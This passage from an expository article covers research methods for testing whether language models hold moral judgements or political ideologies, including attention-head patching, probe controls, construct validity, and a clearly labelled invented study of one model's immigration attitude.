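| Other normative | "… the host when you arrive at a party" | "Greeting" | "Avoiding" | 107 |
| Descriptive | "The harvest after a season of …" | "steady rain" | "severe drought" | 40 |

Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with them about which version was better and what kind of standard was involved. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the other normative pairs 0.2. Without this check, a pair meant to test manners might strike people as a case of cruelty, making it useless as a comparison.

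The researchers put each phrase in two frames, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". They first gave two example sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, so that the model would expect a word of approval or disapproval even without "morally". The score is the probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The model's preference on a pair is the better version's score minus the worse version's.

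### Copying the output of an attention head

A language model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model reaches the end of "Mocking a crying child at the playground is", some heads bring in information about the mocking, and later layers use it to predict the next word.

To measure what one head contributes, Liga and colleagues ran the model on the better version of a pair and saved that head's output. They then ran the model on the worse version, replacing only that head's output with the saved one. If the sentence about mocking normally scores −0.40 and the replacement raises it to −0.30, the head has an effect of 0.10. They repeated this for every head and every pair.

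A large effect on moral pairs does not make a head moral. In an initial search, 442 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on descriptive ones. Almost everything in the model had a larger effect on those prompts, so the researchers converted each effect into a share:

share of a head = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

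Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 on a moral pair and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 on a pair about manners. The first head's effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but its share of the total effect is 0.5 on both pairs.

For each model, the researchers selected the ten heads that differed most between moral and descriptive pairs in the initial search. They then calculated how much of the total effect these heads carried on the new pairs:

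ratio = average share on moral pairs / average share on other normative pairs

The possible explanations predict different results.

| What the heads respond to | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Ratio above 1 | Ratio above 1 |
| Any judgement of conduct | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1 |
| The word "morally" | Ratio of 1 | Share no larger than that of random heads |

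### The same heads judge theft and bad manners

Across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The analysis plan, written before any model was run on the new pairs, treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as showing no meaningful preference for moral content. The word "morally" does not explain the heads' role either, because without it they still carried four to five times the share that ten randomly chosen heads did.

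The heads' role extends beyond judgements of conduct. Their share was about a fifth larger on the non-moral normative pairs than on descriptive pairs about things. In a later exploratory test, the researchers used pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on the normative ones. Losing a raffle is bad for a person but involves no wrongdoing, so the heads seem to take part in a general evaluation of better and worse.

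The models' answers also depended partly on these heads. The researchers replaced the ten heads' outputs with their averages, which removed the information about the particular prompt. With "morally", the preference fell by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other normative pairs. They then used 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, an existing test of moral judgement, including an acceptable one about training an enormous dog to shake hands and an unacceptable one about smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random sets of ten heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

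The models may still make moral judgements despite this finding. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement or apply a general one to moral questions, and a general capacity would still produce real judgements. But the finding does undermine the common practice of calling a component the model's moral sense because it changes moral answers, since the same component may also help the model rank a good harvest above a bad one.

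Removing the heads also had a less consistent effect when the answer took another form. In this test, the prompt listed both versions of a pair as options A and B, and the model completed "I choose Option". Removing the ten heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, but the reduction was larger than that from every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. In two instruction-tuned models, the preference grew. Scores based on "right" and "wrong" and scores based on answer letters may therefore depend on partly different processes in the same model. All the tests used plain text without a chat format, so they describe how the models complete sentences rather than how an assistant answers a user.

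### Features that detect the word "morally"

Researchers also look for moral concepts with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A feature that is active mainly on moral prompts may not represent a moral concept.

Liga and colleagues found between 37 and 222 features in each of 14 autoencoders that separated moral from neutral prompts. For one of the Llama models, they then swapped the last words of the prompts. The table shows the average activation of 91 such features.

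| Content of the prompt | Last word or phrase | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | A neutral one, such as "typically" | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

The features responded much more to the last word than to the subject, and the new pairs confirmed this for all 14 autoencoders. Descriptive phrases ending in "morally" activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Removing the word from moral phrases reduced activation to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level. When the word came at the start of the sentence, as in "Morally speaking", activation was hardly higher than without it.

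The autoencoders captured little of what distinguishes the two versions of a pair, so the models could have moral features that this method missed.

### Whether the models know that a question is moral

The models can tell a moral question from one about manners, so a failure to distinguish them doesn't explain the shared heads. The researchers gave each model five examples, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". For 81% to 92% of the prompts, the model gave the annotators' choice a higher probability than the words for the other four standards, compared with 20% for guessing.

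A phrase's topic alone might reveal the standard, so the study also used 23 sets of "twins" that describe the same act with different victims. For example, one phrase is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and its twin is about your own. A classifier trained on the model's internal states for only the main pairs identified the moral twin 90% of the time.

In eight of the smaller models, the researchers removed or exchanged the direction in the internal state associated with moral words. In seven of them, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2% to 11%, while the preference on other pairs fell by less or not at all. The moral verdict therefore depends slightly on the model representing the matter as moral, but much more on mechanisms it also uses for other evaluations.

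Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters and looked for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal states over scenarios about it and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The resulting directions separated Reddit posts in line with people's labels, and adding a direction to the internal state shifted the model's moral answers predictably. They conclude that models have a structured representation of morality and do more than imitate moral language.

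The two studies are compatible, because a model can distinguish care from loyalty and still use the same heads to turn both into a verdict. But if adding a direction shifts a model's moral answers, that alone does not show that the direction is specifically moral. Liga and colleagues computed a direction from pairs about prudence, manners, taste and reasoning, and adding it shifted moral, other normative and descriptive judgements in all 14 models.

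### Why the comparison set matters

Much of the heads' apparent moral specialisation in the initial search came from the choice of comparison. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", while the descriptive ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". In the smallest Llama model, the average head had 2.25 times as large an effect on the moral prompts as on the descriptive ones. When the researchers compared moral with other normative pairs, all in the "is morally" frame, the ratio was 1.03.

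Intervening on random heads shows how much an arbitrary intervention of the same size would reduce a model's moral preferences. Without that comparison, a drop might only reflect general damage to the model. On the ETHICS scenarios, the contrast between 37% and 3% rules out general damage as the main explanation.

Selecting and testing components on the same data also exaggerates their importance, because some score highly on that data by luck. The researchers therefore tested the heads on pairs that had not been used to select them. They also ran the reverse test, selecting heads on the other normative pairs instead of the moral ones. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on half of the moral pairs had a ratio of 1.04 in favour of morality on the other half, while heads chosen on half of the other normative pairs had a ratio of 1.01 in favour of those standards. Selecting heads for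 morality therefore had almost no advantage over selecting them for the other standards.

### Control tasks for probes

Probes, which read properties from a model's internal state, need a control of their own. A flexible probe with enough training examples may learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task with meaningless labels and comparing the results:

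selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their real task was to identify parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
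|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second does almost as well with meaningless labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

Later researchers questioned how much selectivity shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that there is no good reason to penalise probes for memorising, as selectivity does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe was applied to a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, still presents selectivity as a baseline. The measure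 is most useful for comparing probes on the same model, and low selectivity does not show that the model lacks the property being probed.

A similar control would help with political probes. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The best direction ranked a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one correctly 94.5% of the time. Pushing the model's internal state left along this direction made it continue "Medicare for All would" with praise for fair access to healthcare, while pushing it right made it continue with "a nightmare for taxpayers".

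Some of that accuracy could come from recognising individual politicians by their writing habits. A control task could assign each politician to a party at random and test the probe on new tweets by the same people. High accuracy on these random labels would mean that the probe can identify authors. But even a perfectly controlled probe would show only that the model represents party differences, which it needs to predict what politicians write. It would not show which party's views the model holds, if any.

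Random labels also can't show that a probe has learned a real property other than the intended one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They trained some probes on pairs where the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability, and others on pairs where it assigned the wrong answer a higher probability. All the labels were right, but on the same test questions the first group beat a simple baseline and the second fell below it. This happened in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, including those with a test of social bias.

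They also trained probes only to tell which of two wrong answers the model gave a higher probability. For one Qwen model, such a probe picked the correct answer to 78% of science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. The probes seem to have learned to detect which answer the model gives a higher probability, which is usually the correct one. Such a probe can't independently confirm that a probability expresses a judgement, because it may be detecting the same probability at an earlier stage.

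### Beliefs in attention heads and beliefs in behaviour

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for beliefs inside a model. It used linear probes, with controls, on whole internal states and on single attention heads, and applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Large models distinguished true from false statements well, and pushing their internal states along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as those that define a belief by the role it plays.

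Truth directions are difficult to extend to moral beliefs. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that they are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall a fact, and become unreliable when it has to work out intermediate results. They also varied with the layer and with whether the prompt asked the model to assess correctness. Deciding whether someone may steal medicine for a dying child takes more than recall, so a direction that works for facts about capital cities may not work for moral questions.

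In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede object to the method itself. A model might accept a claim without believing it, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent while preparing the defence. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Both can influence what a system does, be fairly coherent and cover many subjects, so a probe could find a state that meets the four criteria without showing whether it is belief or acceptance. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

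Friedman and Duede compare interpreting a model to studying electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Scientists had tested the fish with signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce narrow signals. Testing with narrow signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier tests had not revealed. Friedman and Duede think researchers likewise need to know how a model behaves in varied conversations before they can interpret its components. They want severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

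This is a good reason not to infer belief from a probe alone, but a weaker objection to experiments that, like Mendozza and Søgaard's, change internal states and measure the effect on behaviour. Behaviour can be ambiguous too. The preference for "justified" over "wrong" looked the same whether it came from moral content or general evaluation, and only interventions on heads separated the two. Friedman and Duede accept that such work is useful, but deny that it is the largest part of the explanation. The test with options A and B supports their caution, since heads that mattered for completing a sentence did not reliably matter for making a choice.

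A moral version of their test would have to distinguish what is at stake in the act from what is at stake in the model's answer. A moral belief about the theft should respond if the model learns that the medicine doesn't work, because that is a reason to judge the theft differently, but not if it learns that the user will win a bet if it says "justified". If an internal state changed in the first case and not the second, and the model's advice changed with that state, that would be better evidence of a moral belief than a probe's accuracy on settled facts.

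## Designing a study that can support a claim about ideology

Nobody knows a model's ideology in advance, so researchers can't check their measure of it against a right answer. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety, so they test a measure's construct validity, which is how well it captures what it is meant to measure.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as a supposed attribute of people that is expected to affect their test scores. To test an interpretation of a score, a researcher works out what else should be true if the interpretation is right. Suppose a questionnaire score correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure either academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. If the score also correlates with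 sweating under other threats and is unrelated to students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relations a nomological network. For the claim that a model opposes immigration, the network would connect the supposed attitude with the model's answers, its writing and its responses to new facts. They add that researchers validate particular inferences from a test rather than the test itself. A questionnaire could therefore support predictions about what a model will write without supporting conclusions about what it believes.

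Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, ask for evidence that different methods of measuring the same trait agree (convergent validity) and that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). Cronbach and Meehl discuss predictive validity, which means that the score predicts some other behaviour.

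Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can affect the score. In one of their examples, in which schoolchildren rated their classmates, the method mattered far more than the trait. Ratings for courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings for honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) applied these ideas to computer systems. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which uses their framework to assess language models as judges of text, they regard validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. They distinguish it from reliability, the stability of a score when researchers repeat the measurement. For example, a model that always answers "A" gets a perfectly reliable score that may be unrelated to politics.

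### An invented study of one attitude

The following study is invented, including all its numbers. Its researchers want to test the claim that model M opposes immigration.

Researchers who want to test the claim "model M opposes immigration" first define its terms. "Model M" means the assistant character, in English, without a persona. "Opposes immigration" means that it prefers policies that admit fewer immigrants over policies that admit more. Hostility to immigrants who already live in a country is a different attitude and would need its own questions. Without a definition, two readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of "aggressiveness", which can mean only open attacks on others or can include repressed hostility.

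The researchers draw 250 proposals at random from a list of 3,000 that members of parliament have made about immigration. They write each proposal in two directions, such as "The government should issue fewer work visas next year" and "The government should issue more work visas next year". They ask M whether it approves of each version and, in a separate prompt, whether it opposes it. They pose each question with "yes" and "no" as the answers and with letters as the answers, in both orders, which gives 16 prompts per proposal. A proposal's score is the average probability of the restrictive answer over these prompts, and a score above 0.5 counts as restrictive. The permitted answers receive 96% of M's probability, so the scores leave out very little of it.

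As a sanity check, the researchers tell M to answer first as a campaigner for lower immigration and then as one for higher immigration. M gives restrictive answers on 94% of the items in the first role and 7% in the second. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check on a scale of attitudes to the church, which had to give different scores to church members and non-churchgoers. If M's scores had been about the same in both roles, the researchers would have had to redesign the test.

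Without a campaigner prompt, M picks the restrictive side on 150 of the 250 items, or 60%. A respondent that picks a side at random would score between 44% and 56% in about 95 of 100 attempts. If M had scored 54%, the study would therefore have ended there, without evidence of a lean.

M's score is 62% on the prompts with "yes" and "no" and 58% on those with letters. If these scores had been 78% and 42%, the overall figure could still have been about 60%, but M would have had no consistent stance. The researchers could then have reported, at most, a lean in one answer format.

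### Changing the topic

M might favour restrictive policies of any kind, so the researchers pair each item with one about another policy, just as stereotype tests swap the group. For example, "The government should issue fewer work visas next year" is paired with "The government should issue fewer building permits next year". M's answers to the 250 pairs are as follows.

| | Restrictive on the other policy | Permissive on the other policy | Total |
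|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive on immigration | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Permissive on immigration | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 130 | 250 |

M is restrictive on 60% of the immigration items and 48% of their partners. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. If M had been restrictive on 57% of the partners, the study could have reported only that M tends to favour restrictive policies.

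The difference alone doesn't show which topic M treats unusually, since M might be neutral on immigration and favour building. A non-political control helps to settle this. For sentences such as "The garden club should plant fewer tulips next year", M chooses "fewer" half the time, so immigration is the topic it treats unusually. If it had chosen "fewer" in 60% of the garden club sentences, the word itself, or a general tendency against expanding anything, would have explained the immigration score.

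### Written answers and a writing task

The researchers next ask M about the same proposals and let it reply in its own words. Two judges who don't know M's earlier scores record which side it takes, if any. M takes a side on 200 of the 250 proposals and favours restriction on 118 of those 200, or 59%. If M had taken a side on only 20 and split them evenly, the researchers could have claimed only that it leans towards restriction when it must pick a fixed answer.

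Finally, M responds to 250 ordinary writing requests, one for each proposal, that don't call for an opinion. One request is for a newsletter item about a hospital that recruits nurses from abroad. Judges rate each text from −1 (favours admitting more immigrants) to 1 (favours admitting fewer). The average is 0.12, compared with 0.01 for texts about the partner policies, where 1 means favouring restriction.

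The researchers also check whether M's answers predict which of its texts lean furthest towards restriction. The correlation with the ratings of M's texts is 0.45 for M's own item scores but only 0.20 for the average item scores of ten other models, so M's answers contain information specific to M. If the other models' scores had predicted M's writing equally well, the link could have come from the proposals, some of which are easier to argue against than others.

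Cronbach and Meehl point out that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the prediction poorly. To explain a failure at this stage, the researchers might suggest that M opposes immigration but that its developer trained it to write neutrally for users. This could be true, but it would be a new hypothesis that needs new data to test.

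### Whether the answers respond to reasons

M could pass all these tests by predicting what an opponent of immigration would write. Studies of moral ability face the same difficulty. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas, the philosopher Joshua May and others distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means giving appropriate answers, and competence means giving them because of morally relevant considerations.

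The paper recommends changing relevant and irrelevant details in the same question. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. It also recommends writing new questions, because models' training data includes the well-known ones along with commentary on the answers.

Most existing studies can't make this distinction. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard such as the judgements of paid online workers. Only 28 tested consistency, and none tested whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict.

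In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) liken matching people's moral verdicts to predicting how people answer mathematical questions. A perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes, so its success would not show mathematical ability. The researchers also found that several models did significantly worse than people when irrelevant details surrounded the morally relevant ones. A test that presents only the relevant details therefore does not measure whether a model can identify them.

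Snoswell and colleagues further object to scoring verdicts against a reference standard because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This objection doesn't directly affect a study of ideology, which doesn't need a correct answer about immigration. But such a study must determine whether M's answers depend on considerations about immigration.

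The researchers therefore add one sentence to each proposal. Some of these sentences are relevant, such as "Hospitals have 4,000 vacancies for nurses", and others are irrelevant, such as "The visa office has moved to another street". People on both sides of the debate judge which sentences are relevant, so that the researchers' own politics don't affect the classification. The relevant sentences change the probability of the restrictive answer by 14 percentage points on average, in the direction the judges expected, while the irrelevant ones change it by 2. If both kinds had changed it by 10 points, M would have been reacting to extra text of any kind.

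This result rules out simpler explanations and makes the claim more useful for predicting what the model will do in cases the researchers haven't tested. The model could still be accurately simulating someone who responds to reasons.

| Control | Rival explanation | Result that counts against an attitude | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner prompts | The readout does not register political positions | Both campaigners get similar scores | None until the researchers redesign the test |
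| Random respondent | Luck | M scores between 44% and 56% | M shows no clear lean on these items |
| Crossed answer forms | Response-form bias | The lean reverses with the labels, order or wording | M leans towards restriction in one format |
| Swapped topic | M favours restrictive policies in general | Partner policies get a similar score | M tends to favour restrictive policies |
| Non-political items | Words such as "fewer" attract M | Garden clubs get a similar score | M tends to choose "fewer" |
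| Written answers | Fixed options create the lean | M rarely takes a side, or takes the other one | M leans towards restriction when it must pick an option |
| Writing task | The lean is limited to questions about policy | The texts show no lean, or M's scores do not predict it | M favours restriction when someone asks for its view |
| Added facts | Any extra text changes the answer | Relevant and irrelevant facts have similar effects | M leans towards restriction when the prompt gives no further facts |

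### From one attitude to an ideology

To attribute an ideology to M, researchers also have to show that its attitudes on different topics are connected. Measuring those attitudes with the same method can make them look connected when they aren't.

Campbell and Fiske discuss a study of whether people have a general attitude to authority. They conclude that it gave no evidence of one, although attitudes to one's father and attitudes to one's boss correlated at 0.64 in interviews. The study also measured both attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. Attitudes to the boss correlated at −0.10 between the interview and the checklist, so the two methods did not measure the same thing.

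Their remedy is to measure several traits with several methods and examine how all the results correlate. They calculated the correlations across people, so a similar study would need many models, or many versions of one model. Suppose researchers measure attitudes to immigration and taxation in 60 models, using both fixed answers and writing tasks, and get these correlations.

| Comparison | Correlation |
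|---|---|
| Immigration in fixed answers and immigration in writing | 0.60 |
| Immigration in fixed answers and taxation in fixed answers | 0.50 |
| Immigration in fixed answers and taxation in writing | 0.35 |

The 0.60 is evidence of convergent validity. The 0.50 could come partly from a habit of agreeing or choosing the first option. The 0.35 is the best evidence of a connection between the topics because both the topic and the method differ. If the 0.35 fell to zero while the 0.50 remained, the apparent ideology would probably be an effect of the answer format.

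These correlations would show that the two attitudes go together across models. To show that they are connected within M, researchers could train M on one topic and test it on the other, as Graham and colleagues did with economics and criminal justice.

### How many items a study needs

The margin of error for the share of restrictive items is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share and n is the number of items. For a share of 60%, the margins are as follows.

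| Items | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 19 | 22 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 250 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3 |

With 250 items, the plausible range is about 54% to 66%. With 19 items, the number of economic statements on the Political Compass, the range is 38% to 82%, which includes a clear lean in either direction.

In this formula, n counts items, not trials. If the researchers sampled each of the 16 prompts ten times, they would have 40,000 answers, but entering 40,000 as n would wrongly give a margin of half a point. Repetition measures M's answers to the same 250 proposals more precisely but adds no information about the other 2,750. Rewording has the same limit, so 50 proposals in five wordings each are much closer to 50 items than to 250.

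Detecting small differences between topics takes more items than detecting the overall lean. In the invented study, 250 pairs were enough to detect a difference of 12 points between immigration and the partner policies. A study of that size would detect a true difference of 6 points only about one time in three, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that M treats the topics alike.

### Registering and reporting the study

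Researchers who see the results first can find a reason to drop a language that doesn't fit their claim or to redefine "restrictive". Registering the plan in advance makes such changes visible. The plan should include the definition of the attitude, the items, the scoring rule, the treatment of refusals and the result that would refute the claim at each stage. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise a theory after a failed prediction, but require them to test the new version on new data, normally before they publish it.

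The report should state the exact model version, the testing dates, the system prompt, the temperature and how much the model reasoned. It should also publish the full prompts and raw answers, because the model may soon be unavailable. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, returned to 50 models after eight months and found only 41 still available.

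A study should also report missing answers. In a later test of 206 models, Plisiecki and colleagues could not score 23, mostly because these models refused to answer many questions. Dropping such models or items can bias a result if refusals are more common on one side of an issue.

### Repairing or replacing human questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues think researchers should stop borrowing questionnaires written for people and build new ones from the ways models differ. In earlier work, they gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and looked at which answers varied together. The models differed most in how far they described themselves as having experiences, which is not a trait psychologists measure in people.

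The two-process theory divides this difference into two parts. One scale covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning (such as "even little things can make me happy"). The other covers distress, loss of control and personal flaws. According to the theory, training a model as an assistant gives it a warm persona and separately discourages it from claiming experiences that seem unsafe.

The evidence for the warm persona is strong. Among 67 base models and their further-trained versions, the warmth score rose in 62, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average. Larger further-trained models tended to have lower distress scores (a correlation of −0.42), while size made little difference among base models (0.11). The researchers had not predicted this pattern and say it needs confirmation.

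A model with a low score can also still produce the same content when it answers as someone else. The quarter of models with the lowest distress scores agreed with distress statements at an average of 0.19 when they answered as themselves, but 0.47 when they answered as a typical person. Similarly, a model might decline to oppose immigration in its own voice but argue fluently against it in a character's.

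Plisiecki and colleagues wrote three forms of their questionnaire with no sentences in common. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 between forms, compared with 0.27 for different scales. They also included pairs of opposite statements to detect a tendency to agree. Adjusting for this tendency reduced the correlation between the two scales from 0.36 to 0.03 in the larger group of models.

But all three forms are still questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability and agreement between very different methods validity, with no sharp boundary between them. By this standard, the 0.84 is closer to reliability. Plisiecki and colleagues limit their conclusions to how models present themselves. They also cite another questionnaire designed for models, whose scores largely failed to predict open-ended behaviour.

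Whether to replace a human questionnaire with a new one depends on the study's purpose. Researchers who want to know how models differ should let the models' answers suggest the categories. But the claim that M opposes immigration uses a category from human politics. A new questionnaire might show that models differ mainly in how readily they take sides, which would be useful to know but would not test that claim. To test it, it makes more sense to keep the human concept and repair the method with new items, opposite wordings and a separate writing task.

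New items also protect against coaching. Cronbach and Meehl note that if coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test but not their performance at school, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Likewise, if a developer trained a model to look neutral on a famous political quiz but the model's writing stayed the same, the quiz would have become a poor measure of the model's politics.

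Some failures come from badly written items. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier study in which small changes to 30 moral scenarios had made models much worse at matching people's ratings. One changed scenario was "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." People found the changed scenarios more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them.

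On a scale from −4 to 4, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger for the changed scenarios. After Dillion and colleagues accounted for confusion and disagreement among people, the difference fell to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. The interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so the models may also have had real difficulty with the changes. In 72 clearer pairs that the researchers wrote, the models' errors were not significantly larger for the changed scenarios.

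The study measured how well models match people's judgements, but its lesson also applies to testing whether models hold judgements of their own. In both cases, researchers should test their items on people and remove the confusing ones before they test a model. Models can help identify confusing items, since GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings. Dillion and colleagues did not test changes in formatting, so researchers can't use their argument to excuse a model that reverses its answer to a clear question when "A" and "B" replace "yes" and "no".
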